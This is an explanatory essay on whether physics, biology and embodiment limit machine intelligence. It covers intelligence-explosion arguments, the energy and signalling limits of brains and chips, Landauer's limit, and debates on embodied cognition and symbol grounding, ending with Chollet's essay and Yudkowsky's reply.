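# Physical and embodied limits on machine intelligence

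## What does it mean to say that the physical world limits intelligence?

Physical and embodied limits on machine intelligence are bounds that bodies, experiments and the pace of natural processes might set on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, however good its software becomes. Some researchers and writers expect these bounds to hold AI back a great deal. Others reply that a good enough reasoner would need far fewer experiments than people do and could speed up those it still needed.

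The disagreement comes from a difference between work that can be tested quickly and work that has to wait on a physical process. A programmer can change a line of code, run the program and learn within seconds whether the change works. A biologist who wants to know whether a compound slows a disease in mice may wait months, because the mice age and sicken at their own pace, and a cleverer biologist would wait just as long for the same study.

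The programmer is running a computational experiment, a test done entirely on a computer, such as running a program, checking a proof or training an AI model. The biologist is running a physical experiment, whose result comes from matter, organisms or people and so takes as long as they do. The test time of an experiment is the time from its start to a usable result. Some physical experiments are faster than computational ones, since some chemical reactions finish in a thousandth of a second while training a large AI model can take months. But more or faster chips will usually shorten a computational experiment, whereas a mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks whatever computers the laboratory owns.

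### Two things called intelligence

People use the word "intelligence" both for the ability to reason and learn and for the power to get results. A brilliant chemist who is imprisoned can reason as well as before but can do far less chemistry. So a limit on getting results need not be a limit on reasoning, and an argument that AI will take decades to cure a disease may not settle whether it will soon reason better than every doctor.

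In an essay on AI as a "normal technology" quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, the Pfizer researcher Luuk (2026) distinguishes intelligence, knowledge and control. Control is the set of actions an agent can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access.

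Luuk's definition of intelligence is comparative. Give two systems the same knowledge and the same computing budget, and ask each for a ranked list of k hypotheses about some problem. Then test the hypotheses and compute

Score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where aᵢ is 1 if hypothesis i passes its test and 0 if it fails, and the weights w never increase down the list, so that a good first guess counts for at least as much as a good last one. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a system whose first and third guesses pass scores 4/6, and a system whose second guess alone passes scores 2/6. The more intelligent system is the one with the higher average score over many problems. On this definition intelligence saves tests by avoiding bad guesses, and it does nothing to the length of a test. That second part is an assumption Luuk builds into the model, not something he discovers with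 it, and a critic can object that a clever agent would look for a quicker test.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It measures this as expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An agent placed in one unhelpful environment, with no tools and nothing to observe, keeps the same score, because the score also depends on how it would do everywhere else. So even under a definition based on goals, a particular machine's physical circumstances affect what it achieves but not how intelligent it is.

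In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) measures intelligence only by what a system does, which sets aside the separate question of whether consciousness needs a living body.

### Five kinds of limit

The physical world can get in a reasoner's way at several points, and different remedies suit different points.

Some limits apply to the hardware. Every computer needs energy, gives off heat and sends signals no faster than light. In a chip that runs at three billion cycles a second, for example, a signal can travel at most ten centimetres per cycle.

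Information limits intelligence when the available data do not settle a question. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of particle physicists, who have more theories than their accelerator data can distinguish between. If two theories assign the same probability to everything anyone has observed, those observations do not change the relative odds of the theories. A thinker can still prefer the simpler theory, but only new observations can provide further evidence.

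A reasoner may also have the right theory but be unable to work out what follows from it. This limit on prediction has two sources. First, the calculation may be too long. For example, one could find perfect play in chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, but Hutter regards that search as infeasible in our universe. Second, the system may be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless.

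Limits of time come from experiments that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as the mouse study. They matter most for serial experiments, which must run one after another because each depends on the result of the last. Ten serial experiments of six months each take five years, even with a hundred extra laboratories. According to Hutter, if an agent and its surroundings speed up together, nothing changes between them. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. He suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information, though he admits that this is far from clear.

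Finally, there are limits on action, where the agent knows what to do but lacks the hands, tools or permission to do it. An AI system might design a promising vaccine but have no laboratory to make it in and no regulatory approval to test it on volunteers.

A single project can face all five limits. A search for a cancer drug may need more computing than its budget allows, lack data on how the tumour behaves, involve molecules too complicated to simulate, and have to wait for animal studies and then for regulatory approval. More chips would relieve the shortage of computing and might help with the simulation, but they would not speed up the animal studies or the approval.

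### The intelligence explosion

Critics raise these limits mostly against the British statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had already described an "explosion" after which people would hand every problem of science and technology to machines.

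Chalmers broke the argument into steps. People will build human-level AI, soon afterwards there will be AI that outdoes every human, and soon after that there will be superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. The last step also assumes that a designer who is smarter by some proportion can build a successor that is smarter by at least that proportion. If the gains shrink instead, say from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the process may never become an explosion.

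Chalmers also distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but not better. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of research, and that human-level AI takes over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time speed would have passed every finite level. Chalmers says that physics forbids this, but the example still shows that a speed explosion requires every part of the work, including the manufacture of new chips, to speed up along with the thinking.

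Good's argument has the same weakness. He counted design among the intellectual activities, but someone has to manufacture and test a chip before its designer can know whether the design is any good. A smarter designer greatly speeds up this cycle if thinking takes most of the time, but only slightly if manufacturing and testing do, at least until the designer finds better ways to manufacture and test.

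Physical limits can also hold back the effects of an intelligence explosion without slowing the explosion itself. Chalmers uses the term "correlation obstacle" for cases where a self-improving ability grows but other abilities do not grow with it. For instance, machines might rapidly get better at programming but improve more slowly at curing disease, because patients would respond to treatment no faster than before. This would still be an intelligence explosion of a kind, but it would not transform medicine at once.

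### Ceilings, speed limits and missing tools

The claim that the physical world limits intelligence can be made in three strengths. The strongest is that there is an absolute ceiling that no system can pass, however long it has. In tic-tac-toe, for example, no one can outdo a player who follows the best strategy, so a superintelligence would do no better than a careful child. On Hutter's general measure of intelligence, a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the maximum score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines can only approach it.

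Physics also sets upper limits on computation. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* lists three: no signal travels faster than light, erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, and a device with energy E can carry out at most 4E/h operations per second, where h is Planck's constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd adds that the number of independent ways a device's parts can vary limits how much information it can process.

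These ceilings are so high that they give no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. If a computer could use all the energy in one kilogram of matter, the formula would allow it about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, while the estimates that Hutter cites for the human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. Computers are closer to the heat limit, but still far from it. By the figures in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules each time it switches, roughly 3,500 times as much. Even the best use of more operations per second might add less intelligence than these numbers suggest. But Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper bound on intelligence, and Hutter doubts that people are already near it, though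 he cannot rule it out.

A speed limit is a weaker claim, because it restricts how fast machines improve but not the level they can eventually reach. The philosopher Ord (2026) makes this distinction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. AI can improve AI through many feedback loops, some much longer than others. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools can take seconds, designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the ultraviolet printing process behind today's finest chips takes decades. Ord thinks that each loop probably has a shortest possible duration. If so, growth can never reach infinity in a finite time, as it does in the four-year sum above. Growth would instead be linear if each loop added a fixed amount, and exponential if each added a fixed proportion.

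Progress can still be fast under that kind of speed limit. Suppose each loop takes six months, the shortest time possible, and doubles some measure of ability. After five years the measure has doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its starting value. Showing that experiments take irreducible time therefore does not show that progress will look slow to anyone living through it. A critic also needs to say how long the experiments are, how many must run in series and how much can be learned from each.

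The weakest claim is that machines lack the tools for now. Physicists cannot choose between their theories with today's accelerators, but a bigger accelerator might let them, and an able enough AI might help to build it. A missing tool is often hard to tell from a speed limit. The biologist's months of waiting are a speed limit if the question can only be answered with a living mouse. If it could be answered in a week with a dish of cells, but nobody has worked out how, the delay is due to a missing tool. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI could advance science is about whether a given experiment is held back by a speed limit or a missing tool.

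### The main camps

People who say that the physical world limits intelligence have different limits in mind. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on having and using a body, and the AI researcher François Chollet, in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, ties intelligence to the body and surroundings in which it develops. In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the pace of experiments limits progress, and he uses the title as a name for the opposing belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, focuses on computing hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Luuk, are mainly concerned with what an AI system has the power or permission to do.

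Amodei takes a middle position. He expects the outside world to hold a very capable AI back at first, but less as it finds ways around the obstacles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from superintelligence, goes further. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, it expects a superhuman reasoner to need fewer tests and to find faster ones.

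## What limits does biology set for the brain, and do machines escape them?

Evolution shaped the human brain under constraints that have little to do with thinking. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, an adult has to find enough food to fuel the brain, and every signal has to travel along living cells. Computers face none of these constraints, which is a reason to expect that machines could go well beyond human intelligence. They still have to obey physics, though, and large computers have some of the same problems as large brains.

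### Why brains do not simply grow

An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, it makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body spends at rest. In newborns the share is 65%. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues concluded that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during demanding tasks than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). Most of the brain's energy therefore goes to maintaining its network of neurons and keeping it ready.

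Signaling also uses a lot of energy. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that computation in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses only 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) reports that the energy supply limits neurons in the human cortex to firing less than once a second on average, although a neuron can fire hundreds of times a second in a burst. The most efficient arrangement keeps between 1% and 16% of neurons active at any moment.

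A larger brain also has to give a larger share of its volume to wiring. The cortex has grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and local connections, and white matter, which holds long-distance fibres called axons. The number of these fibres grows in proportion to the volume of grey matter, G, and their average length grows as G^(1/3), so the volume of white matter should grow as G^(4/3). White matter takes up 44% of the human cortex. If the grey matter grew eightfold, the white matter would grow sixteenfold and take up 61%. Measurements on 59 mammal species give a lower exponent of about 1.23, which would reduce that share to 56%.

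Longer axons mean longer delays unless the axons also get thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. In a brain twice as long, wide and tall as a human one, signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, so the axons would have to be four times as wide. Each signal would then use eight times as much energy (four times for the width and twice for the distance), and each axon would fill 32 times the volume. In real large brains, most axons are about as thick as in small ones, with a few very thick fibres added, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. Signals between distant regions therefore take longer in a large brain.

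Shrinking the neurons would shorten the distances, but noise limits how small they can be. A neuron produces electrical pulses by opening ion channels, which are protein valves in its membrane. Heat alone can open or shut a channel, so a neuron needs many channels to produce a dependable signal, and a thin axon has room for few. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of channels, so doubling the ratio takes four times as many channels and four times the energy.

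Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators worked out how thin an axon can be. Laughlin told Scientific American that axons became "impossibly noisy" at about 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, while in a review, he and Sejnowski put the minimum at about 0.1. The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second. Since the average axon in a mouse's cortex is only 0.3 micrometres wide, there is little room for axons to evolve to be thinner.

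A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram, yet bees find their way through mazes and landscapes about as well as mammals do. An elephant's brain is five million times larger, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, leaving about 6 billion for everything else. Humans have about 20 billion in the neocortex alone, according to *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay which argues that brains are close to the best that physics allows. The same essay gives the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion, so even the number of neurons in the neocortex does not match intelligence neatly.

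The human brain can hold 86 billion neurons partly because most primate neurons stay small as the brain grows. A rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms. Food also limits the number of neurons. The other great apes spend up to eight hours a day foraging to feed brains of 20 to 40 billion neurons, and the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors got past that limit only by cooking, which lets the body take more calories from the same food. Birth may be a further limit, because a bigger head might not fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. A bigger body could make room for it, but would also give the brain more skin and muscle to manage. A cow is no smarter than a mouse, even though its brain is more than 100 times the size.

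In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Laughlin says these constraints more likely lead to diminishing returns than to a hard limit like the speed of light, with each further increase in the brain's resources bringing a smaller gain than the one before.

### Could human science be a product of these limits?

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) argues that natural selection should leave a species with only those mental abilities whose benefits outweigh the resources the brain needs to support them. He therefore doubts how much people can ever understand. If a complete account of physical reality requires an ability that never helped anyone survive on the African savanna, and that is not a by-product of one that did, then humans lack it, and their science and mathematics will stay incomplete however long they work.

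Wolpert finds a sign of this narrowness in the form of mathematics. Every proof is a finite sequence of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set. Human language has the same form. Reality may happen to suit the kind of expression people evolved for talking to each other, or people may notice only the part of reality that suits it. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot form the idea of a question, and Wolpert asks whether there are ideas just as basic that people cannot form.

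The evolutionary step in this argument is weaker than it looks, because abilities that evolved for one purpose can serve others. People developed quantum mechanics, for example, though nobody on the savanna needed it. Wolpert raises this puzzle himself and suggests that tools and culture greatly extended the abilities people already had, perhaps without adding any new kind. He also offers a crude statistical argument that humans probably can't fully understand reality because no other species can. The same reasoning would have wrongly predicted that humans can't do algebra, since no other species can do that either.

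If Wolpert is right, machines still might not do better, because a digital computer also works on finite strings of symbols. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists AI-written proofs, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. These Lean proofs have exactly the form that Wolpert finds confining. A machine can hold more in working memory than the seven or so items that Wolpert attributes to humans, and it can follow proofs too long for any person. But if there is a limit on what proofs of this form can express, whatever their length, it would apply to machines too.

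### The least energy a computer can use

Erasing a bit always gives off some heat, because it means setting the bit to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. Two possible states become one, and thermodynamics requires the lost difference to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, which means heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest possible amount,

E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this gives 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most 20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

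A practical machine would fall well short of that. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a switch that used only Landauer's minimum would either be wrong half the time or take forever. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* treats tens of kT per bit as ambitious but realistic, and at 40 kT the same 20 watts would allow about 1.2 × 10²⁰ bit operations a second. In principle, a computer could use less than Landauer's minimum if it never erased information, so that each step could be reversed. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* considers such reversible computing unlikely to work at the speeds processors need.

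Estimates of the brain's computation depend on what counts as an operation. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts each signal arriving at a synapse, the contact between two neurons. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.7 signals a second at each, the total is 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) describes an older estimate by Ralph Merkle of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on the energy a nerve signal needs for each short stretch of axon. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives figures per joule that come to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷.

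| What 20 watts pays for | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Bit erasures at Landauer's minimum, 300 K | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Bit operations at 40 kT each | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Brain, from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |
| Brain, Merkle's estimate | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |
| Brain, from Olin-Ammentorp | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Most of 170 AI chips, from Olin-Ammentorp | below 7 × 10¹³ |

On Olin-Ammentorp's figures, one synaptic operation in the brain uses 10 million to 100 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. Logic gates in modern chips use between a thousand and a million times that minimum each time they switch, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). But a single multiplication takes many switches, so the lower figure per switch does not make chips more efficient than brains. Most of the AI chips in Olin-Ammentorp's survey still perform fewer operations per joule than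 the low estimate for the brain. Some that calculate with low-precision numbers match or beat that estimate, and on current trends the gap could close within a decade.

Machines already use less energy than the brain on some whole tasks. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain spends about 6 joules per word, and Olin-Ammentorp found that language models on standard Nvidia chips used less energy per word. The chips are that efficient only when they serve many users at once, because fetching the model's stored numbers from memory takes so much energy that many requests have to share each fetch. A brain doesn't need to do this because its synapses hold an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes where the brain uses them, while the highest-capacity chip system in the survey held 0.288 terabytes.

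The brain's energy advantage seems greatest in learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a fairly small language model, with 10 billion adjustable numbers, takes about as much energy as a human uses in 25 years. At 100 watts for the whole body, that is about 22 megawatt-hours. Larger models take far more. But each person has to be educated separately, while engineers can copy a trained model as often as they like, which reduces the training energy per copy.

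*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* claims that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need more energy than civilisation can supply. The paper compares a 12-watt brain with Frontier, a supercomputer that draws 21 million watts. However, Frontier's speed rating is for high-precision arithmetic, and according to figures in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, AI chips perform 100 to 1,000 times as many operations per joule by using lower precision. Superintelligence might still need enormous amounts of energy, but this comparison is poor evidence of how much.

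### Distance, heat and the size of transistors

Machines have a clearer advantage in signal speed. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while wires carry them at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres a second. A signal therefore takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Ignoring delays in switching equipment, a signal crosses a data centre 300 metres long in 2 microseconds, about 1/750 of that time. In 1.5 milliseconds, it could cross a computer 225 kilometres wide.

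But a computer also works in much shorter steps than a brain. A neuron needs about a millisecond between its fastest pulses, and a signal can cross the brain in one or two of those intervals. A chip that runs at three billion cycles a second would go through 6,000 cycles while a signal crossed the data centre. Crossing the data centre therefore takes far more steps than crossing the brain, and its designers face a version of the elephant's problem. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, warn that as models grow, moving data between chips and memory can take longer than the calculations, so adding hardware helps less and less.

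Packing the parts closer together would shorten the distances between them but leave less surface for heat to escape through. According to *Brain Efficiency*, the brain sheds about 10 watts through a hundredth of a square metre. That is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong sunlight delivers. If the brain were a tenth as long, wide and tall but used the same power, each square metre would have to shed 100 times as much heat. If it could cool only by radiation, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium. Chip makers manage heat by keeping processors flat and attaching large heatsinks, which leaves less room for connections to memory.

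Smaller transistors have much the same noise problem as thinner axons. Engineers tune silicon's electrical properties by adding a few atoms of another element, such as boron, and in a small enough transistor, adding or removing a single atom changes how it behaves. Scientific American estimated that this becomes a problem at around 10 nanometres. Engineers can respond with a new design or material, whereas evolution has to modify what is already there. *Brain Efficiency* estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 used only about 10 to 100 times the practical minimum energy for the same work. Since an operation at 40 kT uses 58 times Landauer's minimum, those chips would be using roughly 600 to 6,000 times Landauer's minimum, which overlaps the low end of the range for modern logic gates.

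### Are brains already close to the limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which leaves machines plenty of room to improve on it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* replies that he is measuring against the wrong limit. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules. A machine a million times as efficient would use 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation. That is less than a single reliable bit operation needs, and a synaptic operation is closer to a multiplication than to a bit operation.

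*Brain Efficiency* estimates how much energy that multiplication should take. A synapse adds up signals by letting charged particles through, and more particles give a more precise result. A precision of 8 bits takes about 100,000 particles at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to 0.16 watts. The essay allows up to 1 watt for these operations and up to another watt for the wiring, so a brain that uses 10 watts would be within about a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency. The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption of 8 bits, because the essay itself says that most synapses are considerably less precise, and lower precision would need much less energy.

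Other estimates of the brain's efficiency vary widely. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts it at 79% of the physical maximum, while *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* finds that neural computation is 10⁸ times less efficient than the ideal. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) sets out the calculation behind the 79%. The calculation assumes that the brain can do 6.24 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second and erases 128 bits in each, which would take at least 2.37 watts at body temperature. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication. With Olin-Ammentorp's upper figure of 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the minimum falls to about 0.0003 watts and the efficiency to 0.009%. The 79% therefore depends mostly on the assumed number of operations, and it gives little reason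 to think that evolution has no room left to improve the brain's efficiency.

The case in *Brain Efficiency* is better, but it concerns the resources needed to do what synapses do, and does not show that a machine would have to do the same things to get the same answer. A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers with far less energy than a person does, because its circuits suit the task. Yudkowsky makes a related point about speed. A chip can carry out a billion consecutive steps in a second, while a neuron can carry out about a hundred, and some problems take much less computation to solve in a long chain of steps. *Contra Yudkowsky* answers that today's AI runs on highly parallel chips, which resemble the brain in this respect, and that evolution and human researchers have kept arriving at similar designs. That is some evidence against a vastly better method being easy to find.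 Yet by the estimates that Genewein and colleagues collect, better algorithms alone have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance between threefold and sixfold a year, so the methods of a few years ago were clearly not the best possible.

### How much does a machine gain?

Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, a machine that only matched its efficiency could still think much faster. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a brain-like circuit running a thousand times faster than a brain would use about 10 kilowatts and need about as much cooling as a graphics chip. It would get through a year of thought in just under nine hours, using about 88 kilowatt-hours, the same energy the brain uses in a year. High efficiency in the brain therefore limits how far machines can reduce the energy per thought, but they could still have more thoughts in a day by using more power.

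Machines can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much as 50 million brains. Biology therefore gives no reason to treat human intelligence as a maximum. The size of the birth canal, the hours available for foraging and the width of axons explain why human brains stopped where they did, and none of these limits applies to a data centre. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

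It is much harder to say how much the extra computing power would increase ability. If ability grew in proportion to computing, 50 million times the computing would bring 50 million times the ability. If each equal step in ability took ten times as much computing as the last, the same increase would bring fewer than eight steps. Genewein and colleagues consider both patterns possible, along with anything in between. We cannot tell which is right by studying neurons, because diminishing returns in a brain may come from its need for wiring and food or from the difficulty of the problems themselves, and a machine would escape only the first kind.

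## Does intelligence need a body?

Anyone who compares a brain with a data centre assumes that thinking happens inside the brain. Supporters of embodied cognition reject that assumption. If they are right, a machine with far more computing power than any brain could still lack the body that intelligence requires.

Embodied cognition covers three claims with different consequences for machines. The constitutive claim is that a body is part of what thinking is, so a system without one cannot think, however much it computes. The developmental claim is that a mind needs a body to become intelligent but might do without one afterwards. Engineers could then train an AI system in a robot and copy it to a million computers without robot bodies. The informational claim is that a body is one useful source of information. Photographs, instruments and other people's reports could replace much of what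 it provides, so a machine without a body might learn more slowly but could still become intelligent.

### Seeing the whole before the parts

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people perceive a whole before its parts. The haze on an apple's skin looks like moisture to someone who thinks the apple is fresh, but like dust to someone who thinks it is wax. Listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds, depending on the meaning they expect. Someone who reaches for water but drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first, and can tell whether the milk is fresh or sour only after guessing that it is milk.

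According to Dreyfus, these guesses rest on a background that people ignore without shutting it out. We see a house as having a back even when only the front is in view. He thought a computer must either store a fact explicitly or lack it, and must build every whole from separately defined parts. He traced the human ability to the body's power to move and handle things, and concluded that a computer following programmed rules could not reproduce it, even with wheels and mechanical arms.

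Speech recognition was one of Dreyfus's main examples. The machines of the time could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns, and he wrote that no one knew how to begin building one that could take dictation. Phones now do this routinely, and language models use the surrounding words to interpret each word. They learned to do so from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but wrong that context-dependent perception of this kind needs a body. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the computer scientist Seymour Papert (1968) had already mocked Dreyfus's earlier prediction that a computer-controlled arm would be too slow to play ping-pong.

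Dreyfus did not think AI was impossible in principle. According to a summary of *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which he later wrote with his brother Stuart, a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body more or less like ours and an upbringing in a similar society.

### Moravec's paradox

Dreyfus also noticed that computers did well at logic, which people had thought uniquely human, and badly at recognising patterns, which animals do easily. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human job within twenty years, but even he thought they would reason flexibly long before they had comparable senses, hands and legs.

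The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is easier to get a computer to play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that natural selection has refined seeing and walking for so long that they feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

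In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that sensing, moving and surviving took about 3.5 billion years to evolve, whereas symbolic expert knowledge is only a few thousand years old. He concluded that AI researchers should start with the older abilities and build complete "Creatures" that deal with the real world from the beginning. A Creature runs many simple processes side by side, each connecting perception to action, with no central model of its surroundings. One process might steer a robot away from obstacles while another makes it explore. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that these robots contain about as much representation as traditional AI systems do, and that Brooks gave up central control rather than representation.

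How long an ability took to evolve does not tell us how hard it is to engineer, because evolution and engineers work under different constraints. Reasoning does not have to come last, either. Language models learned to write programs and prove theorems without first learning to control an insect-like robot. Moravec's paradox counts against the view that reasoning depends on bodily skill, because if a computer can reason well while no robot can yet move like a toddler, then the reasoning did not need the movement.

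A machine can also act in an environment without having a body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed that researchers study agents inside real software, such as operating systems and databases. An agent there perceives by reading files and acts by running commands, and experiments on it cost far less than experiments on robots. It has the contact with a real environment that Brooks demanded, but it learns nothing about weight or friction.

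### Can words get their meaning from other words?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a different problem in a 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find each word defined by other words they didn't know. Harnad proposed tying some words directly to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse". So even on Harnad's account, only some words need direct contact with the world.

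Language models seem to be in the same position as the learner with the dictionary. They represent a word by numbers that reflect which other words it appears with, as Trott points out in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*. Some psychologists think that people understand a sentence through embodied simulation. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, define this as the activation of sensory, motor and emotional representations that reflect the experience described. If understanding requires such simulation, then a model trained only on text does not understand language, or at least not as people do.

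But besides definitions, a library holds recipes, accident reports, timetables and directions, and the patterns in them partly follow patterns in the world. A reader who saw enough timetables could work out roughly which towns lie near each other without visiting any of them. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) lists studies that recovered the positions of pieces in board games and coordinates in space and time from the internal workings of language models. Philosophers can still dispute whether such structure amounts to meaning, but for what a machine can do, it matters more that the structure is there to use.

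### Chollet's case against a brain in a jar

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* used embodiment in an argument about how fast AI can improve. He argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system and that improving the brain alone cannot raise it without limit.

Chollet begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialized for a particular way of life, such as being an octopus or being human. He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus would survive for more than a few days, because it comes prepared for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. He also says that children who grow up without human contact never develop human intelligence. He therefore compares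 improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

Chollet then argues that the environment, rather than the brain, now limits intelligence. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges. People with exceptionally high IQs today do not have exceptional power over the world, which he takes as a sign that they lack opportunities to match their ability.

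Finally, he argues that most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. In his view, civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and no single AI system will be able to design a better one on its own, just as no single person can. AI will contribute to a process of improvement that has been under way for centuries. Whenever one part of that process speeds up, other parts become bottlenecks, so he expects progress to stay roughly linear.

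### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. He accepts that every mind needs an environment, but denies that this makes all minds equally narrow. People can work on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon obeys the same physics as the Earth.

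That is also his answer to the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem averages over all possible problems, and most of those contain no pattern. Suppose that every sequence of coin flips is equally likely. Two sequences of 1,001 flips begin with a thousand heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. Since the two are equally likely, the first thousand flips give no clue about the next one. No method of learning can succeed in such a world, but the real world has patterns that can be learned.

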